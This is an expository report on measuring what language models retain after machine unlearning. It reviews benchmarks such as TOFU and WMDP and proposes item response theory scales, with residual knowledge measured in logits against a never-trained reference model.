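# Using item response theory to measure what language models still know after unlearning

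## What unlearning is meant to remove, and how success is scored

Machine unlearning means making a trained model lose chosen information without retraining it from scratch. Most current work concerns large language models, which learn from huge collections of text and can pick up private people's details, passages from copyrighted books and facts that would help someone build a weapon. Developers may want to remove such information for safety reasons, because copyright holders sue, or because privacy law in several places gives people a right to erasure.

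A fact in a language model has no address, so it can't be deleted like a row in a database. Cong, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* that many training examples can support the same answer, that the answer can appear in many paraphrases, and that it can overlap with knowledge the model should keep. Retraining without the unwanted text would solve the problem, but it is too expensive to do for every request. Unlearning methods instead alter the finished model, usually with a short run of further training that changes its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned.

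### The model that never saw the data

The training data D consists of a forget set F, which unlearning should remove, and a retain set R, which the model should still know. The standard definition of unlearning compares the unlearned model with a never-trained reference, which is a fresh model trained on R alone. This reference may not exist, but one could train it with enough money. It shows how a model behaves when it never learned the material in F.

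Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, call unlearning exact when it yields models with the same probability distribution as models trained on R. The definition compares distributions because training involves chance, so two runs on the same data end with somewhat different weights. Large models rarely meet this standard, so most work uses an approximate version, in which the distance between the two distributions must not exceed a tolerance τ. Researchers can choose how to measure the distance, but the comparison is still with models trained on R.

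The target score is therefore above zero. In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had never seen a set of invented biographies. The model predicted the answers to questions about them one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, with the earlier part of the true answer in view, and got 61% of the tokens right. Much of any answer consists of what Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, call structural tokens, which are function words, punctuation and stock phrasing that a model would produce anyway.

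Pushing a model below the reference is therefore also an error, and Cong and colleagues give a lower bound on its size. Suppose the never-trained reference gives some group of answers a probability of ρ, and unlearning limits the model to at most α, where α is smaller than ρ. The two models then differ by at least ρ − α in total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability they assign to any group of answers. If the reference would give a plausible answer 30% of the time and the unlearned model may do so at most 1% of the time, the distance is at least 0.29, however well the method behaves otherwise.

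### Removing data and removing a capability

Many papers use "unlearning" to mean making a model unable or unwilling to do a certain kind of thing. Yoon and colleagues object to this use, arguing that a request to forget bomb-making does not identify a set of documents. Someone has to make a policy decision about whether the request covers only step-by-step instructions or also a good deal of ordinary chemistry. They would reserve "unlearning" for the removal of specified data and use "suppression", "editing" or "refusal" for the rest.

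Unlearning can meet either aim without meeting the other. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model trained on worked mathematical solutions that its developer had no right to use. After unlearning, the model fails on those same problems but still solves similar ones. If it learned that skill from the solutions, their influence remains. If a model trained without them would also have the skill, unlearning doesn't have to remove it.

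When the forget set is a known collection of documents, researchers can, at least in an experiment, train a model without it and use that model as a reference for measuring unlearning. No such reference exists when the target is a capability that a model drew from countless pages of its original training text. The field has not limited the word "unlearning" to the first case, and *Where, What, and How to Forget* (Das and Roy, 2026) uses the term "capability unlearning".

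Three methods come up again and again in both settings.

- Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse. Training normally adjusts the weights to make the text in front of the model more probable, and gradient ascent adjusts them to make the forget set less probable. A common variant, gradient difference, trains normally on the retain set at the same time.
- Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the answers in the forget set as rejected examples and lowers their probability relative to a reference model.
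- Representation misdirection (RMU) works on the model's internal activity. It steers the activations that forget-set text produces at one layer towards a random direction, while it holds the activations for other text close to what they were.

### TOFU: invented authors and a p-value

*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala et al., 2025) names TOFU, MUSE and WMDP as the most cited and used unlearning benchmarks, and *K-Bench* (Yu, Jiang et al., 2026) still describes them as dominant. MUSE uses news articles and books. The sharper contrast is between TOFU and WMDP, because only TOFU has a reference model that was never trained on the material to be forgotten.

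In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write profiles of 200 fictitious authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers first train a model on all 4,000 pairs and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the data). Because the authors are fictitious, the model can only have learned about them from this training, and training a reference model on only the remaining authors takes little compute. Training on the profiles raised Llama-2-7B's score on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, from 0.36 to 0.98.

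The main score, forget quality, is based on a truth ratio for each question in the forget set. This is the average probability the model gives to several wrong answers, divided by the probability it gives to a paraphrase of the right one, with all probabilities adjusted for length. A low ratio means the model gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the unlearned model's ratios with those of a reference model that was never trained on the forget set. For each possible value, the test compares the share of questions in each model whose ratio falls below it, and takes the largest difference. Forget quality is the resulting p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A high value counts as good forgetting. For a Llama-2-7B model trained on the full dataset,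 before any unlearning, Maini and colleagues obtained about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ on the 10% forget set.

The truth ratio separates models with the forget-set knowledge from models without it fairly well. Dorna and colleagues trained 30 models of each kind and measured how often each metric ranked a randomly chosen model with the knowledge above one without it. The truth ratio did so 95% of the time and ROUGE only 79%, so the two groups' ROUGE scores overlap a good deal.

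The weak point of forget quality is the choice of reference answer. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) applied gradient ascent to the 1% forget set, and the logarithm of forget quality rose from −20.73 to −5.03. The new value still fails the test, but it is a large improvement, and a reader of the output would have seen none because the model still recited forget-set answers word for word. When Cho and colleagues replaced the paraphrased answers with the original ones, the logarithm dropped to −31.05.

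### WMDP: hazardous knowledge and a 25% floor

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) is a public test of knowledge that could help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks. Its questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of the dangerous facts, so that the test does not publish the facts themselves. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. The first release had 4,157 questions. The version in use in 2026 has 3,668, of which 1,273 are on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry (*ICCU*, 2026).

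The score is the percentage of questions answered correctly. Each question has four choices, so blind guessing scores 25%. Li and colleagues used CUT, the forerunner of representation misdirection, to lower the model Zephyr-7B's score on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

WMDP has no forget set in the strict sense, because the hazardous knowledge comes from the model's original training. Instead of comparing the unlearned model with one never trained on that knowledge, researchers compare it with chance. Kim and colleagues, for instance, take accuracy near 25% as the sign of effective unlearning. This baseline is convenient but probably too low. A model that had never read a paper on dangerous viruses could still beat chance by ruling out an obviously wrong option or reasoning from ordinary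 biology.

### Why the scores have no common unit

Suppose an unlearned model ends with a score of 0.2 on its forget set. Yüce and colleagues observe that this is excellent if the original model scored 0.9 and mediocre if it scored 0.4, and that raw scores are therefore "not directly comparable across models or forget splits". Their remedy is to report the fraction of the original score that unlearning removed, here 78% and 50%. (They call this quantity forget quality as well, although it has nothing to do with TOFU's p-value.)

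The fraction treats zero as the ideal score. If the never-trained reference would also score 0.2, both models have reached the right score, and their marks of 78% and 50% differ only because they started from different scores. Dorna and colleagues' results show how much the choice of ideal can matter. On their combined forgetting score, where higher means less knowledge, the never-trained reference got 0.31, gradient difference got 0.97, and SimNPO, a variant of negative preference optimization, got 0.32. Ranking the two methods by highest score favors gradient difference, while ranking them by closeness to the reference favors SimNPO.

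*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) measures progress as the change in score from the original model, divided by the difference between the original and retrained models' scores, and capped at 1. Including the retrained model as a reference is better, but the cap hides any overshoot. Progress is also still measured as a fraction of each model's own gap. Moving halfway from 0.9 to 0.1 and moving halfway from 0.4 to 0.1 both count as 0.5, but there is no reason to think that the same amount of knowledge has been removed.

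Another problem is that percentage scores depend on how hard the questions are. Suppose a model answers 90% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones correctly, and unlearning lowers these to 70% and 27%. On a test with four easy questions for every hard one, its score falls from 78% to 61.4%, a loss of 16.6 points. On a test with four hard questions for every easy one, the same change in the model lowers its score from 42% to 35.6%, a loss of only 6.4 points.

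The same doubt arises with real results. Das and Roy report that their method lowered the average WMDP score from 62.1% to 38.9% for Qwen3-8B, from 58.7% to 39.9% for Gemma-3-4B, and from 56.7% to 40.7% for Phi-4-mini. The final scores are within two points of each other, but Qwen3-8B lost 23.2 points while Phi-4-mini lost 16.0. Neither comparison shows how much hazardous knowledge each model still has, because a point near the chance level may not represent as much knowledge as a point near 60%.

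A p-value is no substitute, because it measures the strength of the evidence for a difference, not its size. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the two models only by the largest gap between their curves, as *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) makes explicit. If that gap is g and the forget set has n questions, a p-value well below 1 is close to 2·exp(−n·g²), so it shrinks as questions are added even if the gap stays the same. The table lists the p-values for a constant gap of 0.10 beside those Kim and colleagues report for negative preference optimization on Llama-3.1-8B.

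| TOFU forget set | Questions | p-value if the gap is 0.10 | Reported forget quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% (2 authors) | 40 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| 5% (10 authors) | 200 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| 10% (20 authors) | 400 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

The collapse in the last column may show that the method copes badly with larger forget sets, as Kim and colleagues infer, but the score could also have gone from good to very poor while the model stayed about equally far from the reference. The reported values fit gaps between the two of about 0.14, 0.10 and at least 0.12, though this calculation is rough because the values are averages over three runs. Statisticians in other fields know well that this kind of test can return a very low p-value for a small difference when the sample is large. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023), a paper on credit scoring, gives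 an example in which the share of men among 100,000 clients moves from 50% to 50.5% and the p-value is 0.15%.

Examination boards have also long needed comparable marks for candidates who sit different papers. Many use item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together, on one scale. Can such a scale, calibrated on the answers of many language models, measure how much more an unlearned model still knows than a model that never saw the forget set?

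## How item response models put models and questions on one scale

Item response theory starts from a table of answers. Each row is a language model, each column is a question, or item, and each cell is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it did not. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI measurement, lists dozens of these tables. The one for MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, covers 48 models and 12,257 questions. The table for LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems that grows over time, is only 88.8% full because older models faced 713 or 880 problems and newer ones 1,055. For WMDP, the lab's collection has the questions but no answers.

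The usual score is the total of a row, which depends on how difficult the items are. In *A Theory of Test Scores*, Lord (1952), a psychometrician at the Educational Testing Service, called this a serious disadvantage. He wanted a measure of ability that would stay the same for a given test-taker when the items changed.

In *On Specific Objectivity* (1977), the Danish statistician Georg Rasch recalled that in 1951 the Danish Ministry of Social Affairs wanted to know how the reading of 125 former pupils with serious difficulties had developed at school. They had been tested on harder texts as they improved, so the number of errors alone did not show how much a pupil had progressed. In January 1952 about 500 schoolchildren each read two or three of the texts. Because these readings overlapped, Rasch could work out how much harder one text was than another, and then compare pupils who had read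 different ones.

### From ability and difficulty to a probability

For questions with right and wrong answers, Rasch gave each test-taker one number, the ability θ, and each item one number, the difficulty b. The Rasch model makes the probability of a correct answer depend only on the difference between them:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

A language model with θ = 1 has a 73% chance on an item with b = 0 and a 27% chance on an item with b = 2. When θ equals b the chance is 50%. (Rasch (1961), in *On General Laws and the Meaning of Measurement in Psychology*, multiplied an ability by an easiness instead of subtracting a difficulty. Taking logarithms turns one version into the other.)

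The scale's unit is the logit, the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. Those odds, P/(1 − P), equal exp(θ − b), so their logarithm is θ − b. A one-logit rise in a model's θ therefore multiplies its odds by 2.72 on every item. Equal changes in percentage points can be different distances in logits. A fall from 95% to 90% on an item is 0.75 logits, while a fall from 55% to 50% is 0.20.

Birnbaum (1968), in *Some Latent Trait Models*, set out a more flexible version with two further numbers for each item:

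P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

This is the three-parameter model. Setting c to 0 gives the two-parameter model, and setting a to 1 as well gives the Rasch model again.

The discrimination a controls how steeply the curve rises. Without guessing, a language model one logit above an item's difficulty has a 62% chance of answering correctly if a = 0.5 and an 88% chance if a = 2. Birnbaum had evidence that real items differ in discrimination. In five multiple-choice tests taken by 3,805 people, the correlation between success on an item and the total score ranged from about 0.31 to 0.67, even without the top and bottom 5% of items. Sampling error could explain only a small part of that range.

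The guessing floor c accounts for lucky guesses. Birnbaum motivated it by supposing that a test-taker either knows the answer or guesses, and that a guess succeeds with probability c. With c = 0.25, the model at θ = 1 has an 80% chance on the item at b = 0 and a 45% chance on the item at b = 2. A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty now succeeds 62.5% of the time, halfway between the floor and 100%. Lord's 1952 theory left out guessing and applied only to questions that a test-taker could not get right by luck.

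In the earlier example, a model falls from 90% to 70% on easy questions and from 30% to 27% on hard ones. Under the Rasch model, these are falls of 1.35 and 0.15 logits, although a single change in θ should produce the same fall on both. A floor of 0.25 brings them closer together, at 1.47 and 0.96 logits. The remaining difference could come either from lower discrimination in the hard questions or from a loss of knowledge that no single ability describes.

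### Why the scale has no zero or unit of its own

Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change the differences between them, so the probabilities stay the same. The analyst therefore has to choose where to put zero. Rasch set the difficulty of one reference item to 0, and Lord set the average ability of the tested group to 0.

The unit of the scale is also arbitrary when discrimination can vary, because doubling every θ and b while halving every a leaves a(θ − b) unchanged. Lord fixed the unit by setting the standard deviation of ability in the group to 1. In the Rasch model, setting a to 1 for all items fixes the unit at one logit. Under Lord's convention, the size of the unit depends on the group, so one unit is a smaller difference in a collection of very similar language models than in a varied one.

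Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, another chapter of the same textbook, compares the resulting scale to temperature in degrees Celsius. On both scales, differences are meaningful but ratios are not. A model at θ = 2 does not know twice as much as a model at θ = 1, and θ = 0 does not mean that a model knows nothing.

Even the spacing of the ability scale is partly a convention. Birnbaum pointed out that we can stretch or squeeze the scale to give any single item's curve whatever rising shape we like. But that choice fixes the scale, so the shapes of all the other items' curves are then empirical facts. Data can therefore contradict the claim that every item on a test has a logistic curve, although for one item alone the logistic shape is only a definition.

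### Rasch's case for the simplest model

Rasch had a mathematical reason for giving items only a difficulty. Suppose that, for a model of given ability, the answers to different items are independent. Multiplying the probabilities for the single items gives the probability of the whole row:

exp(θS − Σxb) / Π(1 + exp(θ − b))

Here x is 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one, S is the number of correct answers, and the sum and product run over the items. Ability θ and the answers appear together only in the term θS, so once S is known, which items the model got right adds no information about θ. This makes S a sufficient statistic for θ.

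For example, suppose a test has two items, with difficulties 0 and 2, and a model answers exactly one of them correctly. The chance that it was the easier one is e²/(1 + e²), or 88%, whether the model is strong or weak. Because this chance doesn't depend on ability, we can calibrate the items without knowing any model's ability. If 88 out of 100 models with exactly one correct answer got the easier item right, the estimated gap in difficulty is ln(88/12), or 1.99 logits.

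Rasch recalled that he grasped the importance of this only in 1959, after explaining a related model of reading speed to the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch. Frisch kept exclaiming that the person's parameter had dropped out of the equation.

Item difficulty also cancels when one compares two test-takers. On the item at b = 0, a model at θ = 1 has odds of 2.72 of answering correctly, and a model at θ = 0 has odds of 1. On the item at b = 2, their odds are 0.37 and 0.14. The ratio is 2.72 for both items. Rasch's 1961 paper required that the result of any well-defined comparison not depend on which items the researcher used or on who else took the test. He later called comparisons that meet this requirement "specifically objective". Without this property, he wrote, comparing people would be like comparing the volumes of a glass and a bottle and getting an answer that depended on the heights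 of some books on a shelf.

In the two-parameter model, the sufficient statistic for θ is a weighted score rather than the number of correct answers. Each correct answer counts for a, the discrimination of its item, so a language model that succeeds only on an item with a = 2 gets a higher θ than one that succeeds only on an item with a = 0.5. The ratio of two language models' odds of success also depends on the item. When the models are one logit apart, the ratio is 7.39 on the item with a = 2 and 1.65 on the item with a = 0.5. The model with the higher θ still has better odds on every item.

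With a guessing floor, no fixed set of weights works, because the best weight for a correct answer depends on the ability being estimated. With a = 1 and c = 0.25, Birnbaum's formula gives a correct answer a weight of 0.97 on an item two logits below the model's level and only 0.35 on an item two logits above it, where a correct answer is more likely to be a lucky guess. The ratio of two models' odds of a correct answer also varies with difficulty. For the models at θ = 1 and θ = 0, it is 2.4 on the item at b = 0 and 1.6 on the item at b = 2.

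Researchers have long disagreed about how much this matters. Followers of Rasch treat his model as a standard and drop items that do not fit it. Others prefer to describe the items they have, and object that dropping items discards information about which ones discriminate well. According to Stanford AIMS Lab, only the Rasch model has a unit that is the same for every item, but the two-parameter scale is good enough for ranking. The lab also notes that, among models in which the chance of a correct answer depends only on θ − b, the Rasch model is the only one whose total score is a sufficient statistic for ability. It concludes that anyone who reports a benchmark percentage as the full summary of a system's ability has in effect assumed the Rasch model.

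AI researchers can partly test this assumption. A person usually answers a question once, but a researcher can give a language model the same question many times and estimate P directly. If the same transformation turns every probability in the table into the sum of a number for the model and a number for the item, the data support the distances on the scale. If no transformation does this, the scale may still give a valid ranking but not a valid unit. A measure of remaining knowledge needs the unit to show how far apart two models are.

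When unlearning is tested with four-choice questions, the simplest item response model underestimates the scores of language models with very low ability. It predicts a score near 0, but such a model would still get about a quarter of the questions right by guessing.

### How precisely a test locates a model

Measurement has two stages, which Truong, Tu and colleagues call calibration and scoring (*Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, 2025). In calibration, researchers estimate the item parameters from the answers of many models. A popular method assumes that abilities follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It alternates between computing the probability of the answers, averaged over that curve, and adjusting the difficulties to raise that probability. In scoring, researchers keep the item parameters fixed and estimate a new model's θ as the value that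 makes its answers most probable.

*The Basics of Item Response Theory* (Baker, 2001) works through the scoring of a three-item test. The items have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 and discriminations of 1.0, 1.2 and 0.8, and the test-taker gets the first and last right. The calculation starts with an ability estimate of θ = 1 and adjusts it by comparing the expected answers with the actual ones. The estimate moves to 0.23, then to 0.32, where it stays. If the answers were all right or all wrong, the estimate would go to plus or minus infinity, respectively, because a more extreme θ would always fit better.

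How far to trust such an estimate depends on how much information the items carry. Suppose that θ rises by a small amount. The chance of a correct answer on a two-parameter item rises by that amount times aP(1 − P), which is the slope of the curve. A single answer is either 0 or 1, and it varies around P with variance P(1 − P). Birnbaum defined information as the square of the slope divided by the variance:

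[aP(1 − P)]² / [P(1 − P)] = a²P(1 − P)

If the answers are independent at a given ability, the test's total information is the sum of the information from each item. The standard error of the estimated θ is then about 1/√(total information), an approximation that improves as the test gets longer. Baker's three items have a total information of 0.66, which gives a standard error of 1.23 logits, so the estimate of 0.32 is too imprecise to be of much use.

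An item is most informative when its difficulty matches the model's ability, because P(1 − P) peaks at 0.25 when P is one half. The table shows how quickly information falls as the gap between difficulty and ability grows, for items with a = 1.

| Distance between θ and b | Chance of success (easy or hard item) | Information per item | Standard error with 100 items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 logits | 50% | 0.250 | 0.20 |
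| 1 logit | 73% or 27% | 0.197 | 0.23 |
| 2 logits | 88% or 12% | 0.105 | 0.31 |
| 3 logits | 95% or 5% | 0.045 | 0.47 |
| 4 logits | 98% or 2% | 0.018 | 0.75 |

A hundred items at the model's own level therefore measure its ability with a standard error of 0.2 logits, or a 95% interval of about ±0.4. Halving the error takes four times as many such items, or the same number with twice the discrimination. These figures assume no guessing. If a model can get items right by guessing, the error is larger, especially for weak models.

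### Linking tests and choosing questions

Suppose researchers calibrate two tests on two groups of models and set each group's average ability to 0. If one group is stronger, the two zeros mark different abilities. Researchers can measure the gap with anchor items, which appear in both tests. Say three anchors have difficulties of −1.0, 0.2 and 1.1 in the first calibration and −0.4, 0.8 and 1.7 in the second. Each is 0.6 higher in the second, so a model at 1.5 on the second scale is at 0.9 on the first. Real anchors never agree this exactly, so researchers average the differences over many of them.

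When discrimination varies, the anchors have to align the two scales' units as well as their zero points. The conversion becomes θ₁ = kθ₂ + m, where k can be the spread of the anchor difficulties on the first scale divided by their spread on the second. Rasch used the same logic in his reading experiment, where pupils, rather than questions, were the anchors, and those who had read two texts linked them.

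A more direct way to link tests is to use items whose parameters are already known, since, as Baker notes, any ability estimated from them comes out on their scale. An easy test and a hard test from the same item bank then give the same θ on average, though not with the same precision. This holds for all three models as long as the items measure the same ability. The test-taker may change between tests, as in Baker's example of a pupil who has extra lessons, but the items must not. Measuring a model before and after unlearning would likewise require the items to stay the same while the model loses knowledge.

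An item bank also lets a tester choose questions while the test is running. Lord (1968), in *Some Test Theory for Tailored Testing*, studied tests in which each item depends on the answers to the previous ones, now usually called adaptive tests. A sensible rule is to pick an item whose difficulty matches the ability inferred so far, so that a correct answer leads to a harder question and a wrong one to an easier question. Lord (1969) examined this rule in more detail in *Robbins-Munro Procedures for Tailored Testing*. Lord (1975), in *A Broad-Range Tailored Test of Verbal Ability*, simulated a verbal test meant for everyone from fifth grade to graduate school and found that 25 adaptive items did at least as well as 50 conventional ones, and much better at most ability levels.

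The gain from adaptive testing should be largest when nobody knows a test-taker's ability in advance, as is the case after unlearning. If a method lowers a model's ability to three logits below the difficulty of a fixed 100-item test, the standard error in the table rises from 0.20 to 0.47, even without accounting for guessing. An adaptive test would switch to easier questions, if the bank had enough of them.

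### From school examinations to language models

In *GIM*, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) credit Lalor and colleagues with bringing item response theory to the evaluation of language software in 2016. Finding enough test-takers was an early obstacle, and in 2019 Lalor and colleagues proposed filling the answer table with responses from neural networks instead of people. In 2021 Rodriguez and colleagues used the method to improve leaderboards, and Vania and colleagues used it to find datasets that no longer distinguished between new systems. Interest grew as testing became expensive. According to Patel and colleagues, Polo and colleagues showed in 2024 that 100 well-chosen items could reproduce the rankings from MMLU's 14,000.

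Item response models are still often used to reduce the number of questions a test needs. Truong and colleagues fitted the Rasch model to 172 language models and 217,268 questions from 22 datasets. Using it to choose questions roughly halved, on average, the number needed to estimate ability reliably. They also trained a system to predict a question's difficulty from its text, so that a new question could be used without first collecting answers from many models. The two-parameter and three-parameter models predicted answers no better than the Rasch model. Truong and colleagues suspect that 172 language models were too few to estimate the extra parameters well, so the result is weak evidence that all the questions separate stronger models from weaker ones equally well or that the models don't guess.

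Other researchers use the item parameters to judge the tests themselves. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks and found various measurement shortcomings. Smaller benchmarks built from selected items agreed better with human preferences. Item response models can also help find individual faulty questions, because more able models should be more likely to answer a sound question correctly. Stanford AIMS Lab describes a separate study of nine benchmarks that used this idea to flag suspicious questions. In the best case, experts confirmed that 42 of the 50 most suspicious questions were invalid, for reasons such as a wrong answer key or a grader that did not accept "$7.00" for "7".

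GIM, a benchmark of 820 reasoning problems from Meta, is a recent example of a full item bank. Patel and colleagues calibrated it on 53 configurations, nearly all of them a language model at a particular thinking level. They used a version of the two-parameter model that accepts partial credit, corrects for lenient graders and handles missing answers. At its highest thinking level, GPT 5.4 failed to return a usable answer 2.3% of the time, which lowered its plain average below that of the next level down. Treating the failures as missing instead of wrong restored the expected order. Other researchers can place a new model on the same scale using the published parameters of the 615 public problems.

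In GIM, Gemma 4 31B had an estimated ability (θ) of 0.17 with a medium amount of thinking and −0.85 with thinking turned off. The weights were the same, so the difference of about one logit came entirely from the thinking setting. Because θ depends on the conditions under which a model is tested, a comparison before and after unlearning has to hold those conditions constant.

### The three assumptions

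Placing models and items on one scale depends on three assumptions.

- Unidimensionality: one ability accounts for all the systematic differences in the models' answers.
- Local independence: among models of the same ability, those that succeed on one item are no more likely than the others to succeed on another.
- Measurement invariance: each item keeps the same difficulty, discrimination and guessing floor in every group of models, including models that have gone through unlearning.

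## Residual knowledge defined as a distance on the scale

To apply such a scale to unlearning, researchers would write items about the subject of the forget set and calibrate them on the answers of many models. They would then fix the item parameters and give the items, under identical conditions, to the original model, the unlearned model and the never-trained reference. Scoring gives each of these models a θ, and the proposed measure is a subtraction:

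residual knowledge = θ(unlearned) − θ(reference)

Residual knowledge is measured in logits. A value of zero means that the items detect no difference between the unlearned model and a model that never saw the forget set. A positive value means that some of the knowledge remains, and a negative value means that unlearning went too far, so the model does worse on the items than one that never saw the forget set.

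Dividing by the distance between the original model and the reference gives the share of the original advantage that is left:

retained share = [θ(unlearned) − θ(reference)] / [θ(original) − θ(reference)]

This index is an illustration devised for this report, not an established measure. It resembles the progress score in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, but it uses logits instead of raw scores, measures the knowledge that remains instead of the knowledge removed, and has no cap. Suppose the original model is at θ = 2, the unlearned model at 0.2 and the reference at −1. Residual knowledge is 1.2 logits out of an original 3, so the retained share is 40%. If a harsher method lowers the unlearned model to −1.5, residual knowledge is −0.5 logits and the share is −17%, which shows that the model has fallen below the reference. The share is unreliable when the original model's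 θ is only slightly above the reference's. If only 0.3 logits separate them, an error of 0.1 in the unlearned model's θ changes the share by 33 percentage points.

The item parameters have to stay fixed because recalibration moves the scale. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (Choi, 2026) simulated 200 test-takers whose abilities never changed, placed them in stronger and stronger populations, and recalibrated the items each time. Under an ordinary item response model, their estimated abilities shifted by 71% of their own spread. Recalibrating with many unlearned models in the population would also move the scale. The average ability would fall, the zero would fall with it, and the results would understate the models' loss of ability.

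Scoring can also distort the distances. Many programs assume that a new test-taker's ability follows the same bell curve as the calibration population's, which pulls estimates towards that population's average. Choi notes that this pull has no upper limit on an ordinary ability scale. On a short test, the pull would bring the estimates for all three models closer together than their answers justify.

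### What logits add to percentages

The main advantage of the distance is that it does not depend on how hard the questions are. The table gives an example under the Rasch model, in which ability falls from θ = 2 to θ = 0.

| Item difficulty (b) | Correct at θ = 2 | Correct at θ = 0 | Loss in percentage points | Loss in logits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | 98% | 88% | 10 | 2 |
| 0 | 88% | 50% | 38 | 2 |
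| 2 | 50% | 12% | 38 | 2 |

The advantage shrinks when every model answers the same questions. Under the Rasch model, percentages then rank the models in the same order as θ. In Choi's simulations, the task was to predict a test-taker's expected score on a bank of 25 items. When test-takers answered only 12 easy items, the typical error was 24 percentage points for the raw percentage and 10 for an item response model. When a very able group answered the whole bank, the raw percentage did better, with an error of 5 points against 9. The scale should therefore help most when studies use different questions, or when an adaptive test selects questions for each model. Percentages may be enough for ranking a few methods on one fixed test.

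### What an interval scale permits

On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, differences are meaningful but ratios of values are not. But ratios of differences stay the same when the zero and the unit change. *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (2021), a paper on scoring search engines, illustrates this with temperature. The steps from 10 to 20 °C and from 20 to 30 °C are equal, and both are 18 degrees in Fahrenheit.

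The retained share is a ratio of differences, so shifting or rescaling θ doesn't change it. If we multiply every θ by 10 and add 50, the three models in the example move to 70, 52 and 40, and the share is still 12/30, or 40%. Dividing the unlearned model's θ by the original model's θ would instead give 10% on the old scale and 74% on the new one.

This does not imply that 40% of the facts remain. The next table gives the expected scores of the same three models. The last column shows how much of the original advantage over the reference remains when we measure the advantage in percentage points.

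| Item difficulty (b) | Original (θ = 2) | Unlearned (θ = 0.2) | Reference (θ = −1) | Advantage left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | 98% | 90% | 73% | 67% |
| 0 | 88% | 55% | 27% | 46% |
| 2 | 50% | 14% | 5% | 21% |

The retained share is 40% in every row when measured in logits. Anyone who wants a figure closer to a count of facts can report the domain score, which is the percentage of the whole item bank that a model at a given θ should answer correctly and so depends on which items are in the bank. Choi proposes a scale that runs from 0 at complete ignorance of a set of tasks to 1 at complete mastery, much as the retained share runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the original model. A position of 0.62 on Choi's scale does not necessarily mean that a person can do 62% of the tasks.

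The 40% figure also depends on the convention used to express ability. In Rasch's multiplicative version of the model, where ability is e^θ, the three models have abilities of 7.39, 1.22 and 0.37, and the same formula gives a retained share of 12%. In both versions, a residual of 1.2 logits means that the unlearned model's odds of a correct answer are 3.3 times the reference's on every item. Residual knowledge in logits therefore has a clearer meaning than the retained share, and anyone who reports the share should also report the distance.

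Specialists disagree about whether θ has equal intervals. *Interpreting gains and losses in conceptual test using Item Response Theory* (2015) uses θ to compare students' progress and treats equal intervals as an assumption. *All metrics are equal, but some metrics are more equal than others*, a systematic review, found three incompatible views in the literature: that only Rasch models give interval measures, that other item response models do too, and that none do.

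Student and Read (2025), in *Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples*, treat interval scaling as testable. If the log-odds of success are ability minus difficulty, success rates must follow certain orderings. In an invented example, test-takers with 14 correct answers succeed on one item 69% of the time, and those with 9 succeed 72%. The stronger group should do better on every item, so the reversal is either chance or evidence against the scale.

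A stricter check, called double cancellation, compares three groups (weak, middling and strong) on three items (easy, medium and hard). Suppose that the weak group does better on the medium item than the middling group does on the hard one, and that the middling group does better on the easy item than the strong group does on the medium one. Adding these inequalities shows that the weak group must do better on the easy item than the strong group does on the hard one.

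Student and Read counted violations of such rules and compared the count with the number that occur by chance in data simulated from the Rasch model. The method worked well with 1,000 test-takers but often missed violations with 250. The 172 language models in Truong and colleagues' study would probably be too few to settle the question.

### Where to put zero

In an ordinary calibration, an unlearned model at θ = 0 has average ability, which does not show whether it has forgotten anything. If θ is instead measured from a reference model that was never trained on the forget set, zero means that the unlearned model has the same estimated ability as the reference.

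Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024) make the related argument in *RESTOR* that successful unlearning should return a model to its earlier state of knowledge, not just remove the unwanted answers. Their clean model, Llama-3 8B, got 65.8% of 1,051 facts about 50 famous people right. Further training on passages with false facts, such as a wrong birthplace for Nelson Mandela, lowered this to between 44% and 61%, depending on how much unrelated text the passages contained. The researchers then tried to make the model unlearn the passages without giving it any of the correct facts.

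In one version of the experiment, the corrupted model scored 45.7%. Negative preference optimization raised its score to 63.4%, close to the clean model's, while gradient ascent lowered it to 35.3%. The KL method, which pushes the model's predictions away from those of the corrupted model, ended at 42.0%.

A test that measured only forgetting would have missed most of this difference. Rezaei and colleagues looked at the questions that the clean model got right and the corrupted model got wrong. Gradient ascent removed the corrupted answer in 88% of these cases and negative preference optimization in 94%. But negative preference optimization restored the correct answer in 73% of them, while gradient ascent produced a new wrong answer in 66%.

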